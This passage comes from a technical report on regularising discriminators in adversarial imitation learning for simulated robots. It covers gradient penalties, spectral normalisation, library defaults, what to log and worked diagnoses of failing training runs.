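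The papers also give different reasons for the penalty. Yin and colleagues use it against mode collapse, where the policy copies only a few of the recorded behaviours. Peng and colleagues report that AMP remains prone to mode collapse on large, varied datasets, even with the penalty. Guo and colleagues gave their discriminator terrain information partly because ordinary AMP can merge different styles into one. On a narrow beam, their robot succeeded in 96.9% of attempts, compared with 86.7% for AMP and 81.4% for T-GMP without terrain information in the discriminator.

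ADP provides the clearest evidence that the choice of inputs matters. Lee and colleagues trained AMP and ADP on data from the same optimised trajectories and then pushed the simulated robot from four directions, changing its velocity by 3 metres per second. ADP stayed upright in 91.4% of trials, compared with 73.4% for AMP, and recovered in 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.8 for AMP.

The number of consecutive time steps that ADP's discriminator receives had an even larger effect. The success rate was 28.1% with one step, 49.2% with four, 91.4% with eight and 33.6% with sixteen. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop at sixteen partly to the larger input and partly to small timing differences between the full robot and the simplified model used to produce the reference data. The policy cannot remove these timing differences either, and the gradient penalty did not stop the discriminator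 from using them.

### Rewards without an adversary

The oldest alternative is motion tracking, in which the reward measures how far the character is from a particular frame of a clip. Peng and colleagues compared AMP with a tracking method on 20 single clips. Tracking had a lower average error on 18 of them, for example 0.076 metres on the backflip, compared with 0.150 for AMP. But tracking needs a hand-written distance measure and a rule for choosing the frame, which becomes difficult with many clips and a task that none of them shows. With one clip and no other task, tracking is simpler and needs no gradient penalty.

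Diwan and colleagues' method, NEAR, learns a reward from the clips before policy training begins. They add noise of several strengths to the recorded motions and train a network to estimate how close a motion is to the original data. With strong noise, the reward changes gradually even far from the clips, while with weak noise it distinguishes small errors near them. As the policy improves, training switches to the reward learned with weaker noise. The noise provides much of the smoothing that a gradient penalty provides in AMP.

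Diwan and colleagues chose this approach because of the problems they had measured in AMP's discriminator, but NEAR performed only about as well as AMP with a gradient penalty.

Replacing the discriminator with a fixed, smooth reward can lose most of the benefit. Lee and colleagues also tested a reward that measures the distance between the robot's behaviour and the average of each type of reference motion, using the same features and data as ADP. With this reward, the robot stayed upright in only 14.1% of the push trials. Distance to an average is a crude measure, since two good strides can differ from the average in opposite ways, so this result is only weak evidence about methods like NEAR.

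### Lipschitz constraints on the policy

Robotics papers also use the term "Lipschitz" for a constraint on the policy, which has a different purpose. A policy that reacts sharply to tiny changes in its sensor readings turns sensor noise into jerky motor commands, which can shake or damage a robot. DAMP has both kinds of constraint. Besides the discriminator's penalty, Shen and colleagues add this term to the policy's loss, following work from 2024 on Lipschitz-constrained policies:

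E[‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²]

Here π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s, and the gradient is with respect to the state.

The penalty depends on how random the policy is as well as how smooth it is. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an average command μ(s), and σ does not depend on the state, the penalty equals the sum of the squared derivatives of μ, divided by σ². With one input, one output and a slope of 3, the penalty is 225 for σ = 0.2 and about 56 for σ = 0.4. If training can also adjust σ, it can lower the penalty by increasing exploration noise without making the average command any smoother.

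A smooth reward does not guarantee a smooth policy. Suppose the state s and the action a both lie between -1 and 1 and the reward is s·a. The slope of this reward never exceeds 1.42, but the best action is 1 for every positive s and -1 for every negative s, so the best policy jumps at zero. Conversely, a policy that always outputs the same command is smooth even if the discriminator is not. A robot may therefore need one smoothness constraint on the discriminator and another on the policy, each tuned separately.

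Many researchers discourage jerky commands through the reward instead. Guo and colleagues subtract a small amount for changes between consecutive actions. This acts on the commands the robot sends over time, whereas the policy penalty acts on how the network responds to its input. DAMP uses both a similar reward term and the policy penalty, but Shen and colleagues did not test either one separately, so it is unclear how much the policy penalty contributed. The policy penalty can also weaken the policy's corrections, so recovery from pushes is worth checking as well as the smoothness of the commands.

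## Monitoring a training run and repairing it

A simulated robot that keeps falling over may have a discriminator that is too steep or one that is too flat. The discriminator may also be fine, and the fault may lie in how the code handles the end of an episode. The learning curve can look the same in all three cases, but a few extra measurements usually separate them. A practical procedure is:

1. Start from settings that have worked on many tasks, and check which of them the library actually applies.
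2. Log the discriminator's slope, its logits and the spread of the rewards from the first update.
3. Use these numbers to decide whether the constraint is too weak, too strong or not the problem.
4. Change one thing, and repeat the run with several random seeds.

### A starting configuration

Orsini and colleagues list the best value they found for each setting. The most relevant ones here are:

| Setting | Value |
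|---|---|
| Policy training | Soft actor-critic, learning rate 0.0003, discount factor 0.97 |
| Learned reward | The logit |
| Episode endings | Marked with an artificial final state |
| Discriminator | One hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, with states and actions as input |
| Constraint | Spectral normalisation with a constant of 1 |
| Discriminator's learning rate | 0.00003 |
| Updates | One per environment step, with 256 expert pairs and 256 policy pairs |
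| Replay buffers | 3 million transitions each |

These values worked well on all ten tasks tested, with only the input normalisation and the discriminator's learning rate chosen for each task. Spectral normalisation is a convenient first choice because it has no penalty strength to tune. A gradient penalty on the logit with k = 1 and λ = 1 is a reasonable equivalent if it is easier to implement.

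With human demonstrations, -log(1-D) is the better reward to start with, and a smaller discriminator with sigmoid activations is worth trying. Leaving actions out of the discriminator's input may also help. Orsini and colleagues suspect that their policies had to move at a different speed from the human, which would make the recorded actions misleading.

Two common additions are best left out at first. One is AIRL's logit shift, which subtracts the log-probability of the action under the current policy from the logit. It significantly reduced performance, mainly with soft actor-critic, and *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* suggests that it is probably why AIRL failed on a simulated driving task. The other is mixing demonstrations into the policy's own training batches. This helped very little, and on Humanoid even one expert transition for every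 256 of the policy's significantly hurt performance. An overfitted discriminator may be the cause, since it gives those transitions rewards that are too high.

### What libraries do by default

*GAILLoss*, the GAIL loss in PyTorch's TorchRL library, leaves the gradient penalty off by default, so anyone who keeps the defaults trains an unconstrained discriminator. When the penalty is on, its default weight is 10. The right weight depends on the target slope and on whether the penalty applies to D or to the logit. Neither is an option in *GAILLoss*, so users have to check the code for both.

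The loss function also returns a copy of the penalty for logging. This copy is detached, so no gradient flows through it, and adding it to the loss would have no effect on the weights.

The GAIL class in the older library Stable Baselines has no named option for a gradient penalty. It uses an entropy bonus of 0.001 and a discriminator learning rate of 0.0003. With a bonus this small, the loss on an expert pair that the policy never visits is lowest at a logit of about 1,000, so in practice the bonus puts no limit on the logit. Orsini and colleagues got their best results with a bonus of 0.03 and a learning rate 300 times lower.

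How often each network is updated also varies between libraries. Stable Baselines sets three policy steps for each discriminator step, while Tianshou sets the number of discriminator updates to four. Two runs of "standard GAIL" can therefore differ a good deal, so the number of discriminator updates per environment step is worth recording.

### What to log

Before training, set aside one or two whole demonstrations that the discriminator will never see. Holding out single steps is less useful, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. It also helps to record a few episodes of random actions, as an example of behaviour that is clearly wrong. Then log the following every thousand updates or so:

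- The length of the logit's gradient at fresh policy pairs and at interpolated points, as a median and a 95th percentile. If it is low at the interpolated points and high at the policy's pairs, the penalty is working but does not cover the region where the policy is. If it is high at both, the penalty is too weak or has no effect.
- The median logit on the training demonstrations, the held-out demonstrations, fresh policy pairs and the random episodes. A large gap between the first two means that the discriminator has memorised its data.
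- The standard deviation of the rewards within a batch of fresh policy pairs. The average reward is less informative, because the policy learns from differences.
- The average episode length, and how many episodes end early.

The spread of the rewards is easiest to interpret alongside the gap between held-out demonstrations and policy pairs. If the spread is 3 but the gap is only 1, most of the variation in reward has little to do with how expert-like the behaviour is. The gap should also shrink when imitation succeeds, but in that case the logits on the training demonstrations approach zero too.

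Scoring the random episodes repeatedly also shows how much the discriminator is changing. The episodes are fixed, so any change in their logits comes from the discriminator and not from the policy. If these logits move by several units between two measurements, the reward is probably changing too fast for the value function to track.

None of these numbers measures success at the task. When no true reward is available, *C-GAIL* provides the Wasserstein distance between the states visited by the expert and those visited by the policy as a substitute. Its experiments used Euclidean distance and 100 episodes from each. The estimate will be noisier with only ten demonstrations, and, like the discriminator, it depends on the scale of the inputs.

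### A single score for the constraint

The score that Blondé and colleagues used to compare penalties condenses the slope of D into one number:

exp(-max(0, ‖∇D‖ - k)²)

A score of 1 means the slope is within the limit. The score was computed with k = 1 at every step of regular evaluation episodes, in which the policy acts without exploration noise. The table lists the scores for weaker penalties alongside the results given earlier.

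| Penalty | Score |
|---|---|
| Interpolated points, λ = 10 | About 1 on every task |
| Interpolated points, λ = 1 | 1 on some tasks, slightly lower on others |
| Interpolated points, λ = 0.001 | Mostly near 0 |
| Noise around expert or policy data, λ = 10 | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task |
| None | Near 0 |

Higher scores went with higher returns, but that does not prove that a low slope causes a high return. The penalty's other effects on the reward could explain the higher returns. Causation could also run the other way, because the score depends on where the policy goes. A policy that imitates well stays close to the expert's data, where the penalty has flattened D. A policy that fails for some other reason may enter regions that the penalty never covered, and get a low score because it failed. Scoring every discriminator on the same fixed set of state-action pairs would rule out this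 reverse causation.

An experiment could also change the reward's slope while barely changing its value. For example, adding 0.05·sin(100x) to the reward of a successful run, where x is one of the inputs, changes the reward by at most 0.05 but its slope by up to 5. If the policy still learned, steepness alone could not explain why the unpenalised runs fail.

The score also has two weaknesses as a monitoring tool. First, a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere gets a perfect score, and so does one whose sigmoid is completely saturated around the policy's data. Second, averaging hides the steepest slopes. If half the pairs have a slope of 1 and the other half a slope of 4, the average score is 0.5, the same as if every pair had a slope of 1.83. The percentiles of the logit's slope avoid both problems.

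Blondé and colleagues note that computing the score at every evaluation step took long enough to reduce the number of training iterations in their 48-hour runs. Computing it on one batch every thousand updates adds almost no time.

### Three worked diagnoses

The numbers in this table are invented but consistent with one another. They describe a simulated walking robot whose expert never falls. The reward is the discriminator's logit, and the gradient penalty is also on the logit. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

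| | Healthy run | Too weak | Too strong | Unmarked endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, training demonstrations | 2.0 | 14 | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| Logit, held-out demonstrations | 1.6 | -11 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| Logit, fresh policy pairs | -1.2 | -12 | -0.03 | -2.0 |
| Logit, random actions | -3.5 | -12 | -0.04 | -2.3 |
| Spread of rewards on policy pairs | 0.8 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Median slope at policy pairs | 0.6 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
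| 95th percentile of slope at interpolated points | 1.1 | 40 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Average episode length | 600 | 150 | 150 | 15 |

When the constraint is too weak, the discriminator gives its training demonstrations a logit of 14 but scores new expert behaviour almost as low as random actions. A policy that walked perfectly would still score about -11 unless it happened to match a recorded pair.

It is best to check the code before increasing λ. As a test, setting λ to 1,000 for a few thousand updates should pull the slope at the interpolated points close to k. If the slope does not move, the penalty's gradient is not reaching the weights, perhaps because of a missing `create_graph=True`. With spectral normalisation, every normalised matrix, including the last, should have a largest singular value of about 1. If the code is correct, the next step is to raise λ tenfold or lower the discriminator's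 learning rate.

When the constraint is too strong, the discriminator barely separates clearly different behaviour. The scores for an expert stride and a random fall differ by only 0.07, not much more than the ordinary variation within a batch. Training and held-out demonstrations score nearly the same, so there is no sign of memorisation. The constraint can be too strong with k = 0 and a large λ, or when the raw inputs have a very small range. The repair is to lower λ, set k to 1 or rescale the inputs. With spectral normalisation, it is to multiply the output by a constant such as 3. Rescaling the rewards afterwards is not enough, because it also enlarges the errors.

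In the last column, the discriminator looks healthy. It separates the expert from random actions, generalises to held-out demonstrations and has a moderate slope. Only the episode length is wrong, because the reward favours falling early. With γ = 0.99, a robot that falls after 15 steps at -2 per step has a return of -28. A robot that stays up for 200 steps and imitates a little better, at -1.5 per step, has a return of -130. A tighter constraint that halved every logit would still leave the robot that falls early with the higher return.

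Marking the endings removes the incentive to fall early. Orsini and colleagues replace each final transition with one that leads to an artificial state, and add a transition from that state to itself. If the discriminator gives this state a logit of -3 because no expert reaches it, the early fall has a return of -286 and the later one -170, so staying up longer earns the higher return.

The marking is wrong if the code treats a time limit as a fall. The expert's data would then contain the artificial state too, and the discriminator could no longer use that state to recognise failure. Counting the marked endings in the demonstrations is a quick check, and for this robot the count should be zero.

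### Changing one thing at a time

It makes sense to fix plain errors first, such as unmarked episode endings or a penalty with no effect. Input normalisation comes next, because it changes what every slope limit means. Comparing regularisers is worthwhile only after these two steps.

Changing one setting at a time can be misleading because the best learning rate for the discriminator depends on the regulariser. It is safer to try each regulariser at two or three learning rates.

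The other difficulty is random variation between runs. In an appendix to *C-GAIL*, DAC's final return on the four-legged Ant averaged 3,268, with a standard deviation of 1,301. The difference between two single runs with identical settings would then have a standard deviation of about 1,840. Averaging five runs per setting would only reduce this to about 820. A single run can reveal a failure like those in the table, but not a slight advantage of one regulariser over another.

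### Other regularisers and their settings

If spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty both disappoint, several simpler methods often do about as well.

Dropout worked best for Orsini and colleagues when it switched off 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden units. They found that including the inputs was important. With 64 hidden units, only about 16 are active in any training step. The discriminator therefore cannot depend on any single input, which makes dropout a good choice when one sensor or joint seems to be enough to distinguish the policy from the expert. It suits precise tasks less well, because half the time dropout removes the measurement that separates success from a near miss. Dropout should normally be off when the discriminator computes rewards, or the same pair will get a different reward each time.

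The best weight decay strength was 10, out of values from 0.3 to 30, which is far higher than is usual in supervised learning. At a learning rate of 0.00003, each update shrinks every weight by 0.03%, so a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 2,300 updates. This value applies to AdamW. Ordinary Adam treats weight decay as part of the gradient and rescales it, so the same number has a different effect. Weight decay is the easiest option to add to an existing discriminator, and it keeps acting however long training lasts. However, it does not set the discriminator's slopes to any particular value, so logging them is the only way to know how strongly it limits them.

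Mixup blends expert and policy pairs in proportions controlled by a parameter α. Setting α = 1, which makes all proportions equally likely, worked best on almost every task. With α = 0.1, about three quarters of the blends would lie within 5% of one of the original pairs, so the discriminator would learn little about the region in between. Mixup is worth trying when the logit is flat over most of the distance between policy and expert. It also avoids the second differentiation that a gradient penalty needs. It is poorly suited to inputs that cannot sensibly be blended, such as the flag that marks an ended episode.

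The simplest change is to lower the discriminator's learning rate, a natural first response when the logits on the random episodes change too quickly. Orsini and colleagues recommend 0.000001 with an entropy bonus, the positive-unlabelled loss or no regulariser, and 0.00003 with the other methods. If the rate is too low, the discriminator may fall behind the policy, and the logits on fresh policy pairs then rise towards those of the demonstrations while the robot still moves badly. Doubling the number of discriminator updates can also help, and slightly improved results on the robot-hand tasks.

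### C-GAIL

*C-GAIL* (NeurIPS 2024) approaches the problem through control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system towards a desired state. Here that state is a policy identical to the expert's and a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere. The paper shows that GAIL would not stay in this state even if it got there, because its objective includes a bonus for random actions that pushes the policy away from the expert's.

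The remedy is a correction that grows with the distance from the desired state, as a thermostat heats more strongly the colder the room is. For the discriminator, this amounts to an extra term in the loss, averaged over both expert and policy pairs:

(c/2) · (D - 1/2)²

The paper calls the coefficient k, but this report uses c to avoid confusion with the target slope. The brackets in the paper's pseudo-code are garbled and could suggest that the coefficient is squared too. The formula above follows from the derivation.

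The theory supports the practical method only loosely. The stability proof covers a simplified one-step problem and needs a correction to the policy, which would require the expert's action probabilities. The practical version omits this correction and has no convergence guarantee. According to the paper's analysis, the desired state is already an equilibrium when there is no bonus for random actions. DAC trains its policy with TD3, which has no such bonus, yet many of the clearest improvements came from adding the method's term to DAC.

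For an expert pair that the policy never visits, the loss without the term keeps falling as D approaches 1. With c = 10, the calculated minimum is at D = 0.65, a logit of only 0.63. With c = 1 or c = 0.1, the loss has no such minimum and D still approaches 1. At c = 1, the term cancels up to half of the gradient that raises the logit, so it slows overconfidence without preventing it. The term limits the height of the discriminator's peaks if c is above 2, but it doesn't limit their slope for any c, so the discriminator can still jump between its extreme values over a tiny distance.

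The experiments with DAC used five tasks, four demonstrations and five random seeds. The number of updates to reach 95% of the maximum return fell from 510,000 to 60,000 on Hopper, but only from 430,000 to 410,000 on Walker2d. On Ant, the return oscillated about a tenth as much. With the original GAIL, runs using values of 0.1, 1 and 10 all generally reached the expert's return earlier and oscillated less.

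The discriminator's learning rate in the DAC experiments started at 0.001, a thousand times the rate that Orsini and colleagues found best without a regulariser, so the regularisation term may help less when the learning rate is already low. The term also lowered some returns. With a diffusion-based discriminator, the return on Ant fell from 5,143 to 4,207. The expert's return was 4,228, so the policy arguably became a more faithful imitation. On the Atari game Seaquest, the return fell slightly, from 1,474 to 1,389.

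C-GAIL is most useful when the policy repeatedly reaches good performance and then loses it, while the logged slopes look normal. It needs one extra line of code and no second differentiation, and it can be combined with a slope constraint. If the logs show steep peaks around the demonstrations, a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation addresses the problem more directly.
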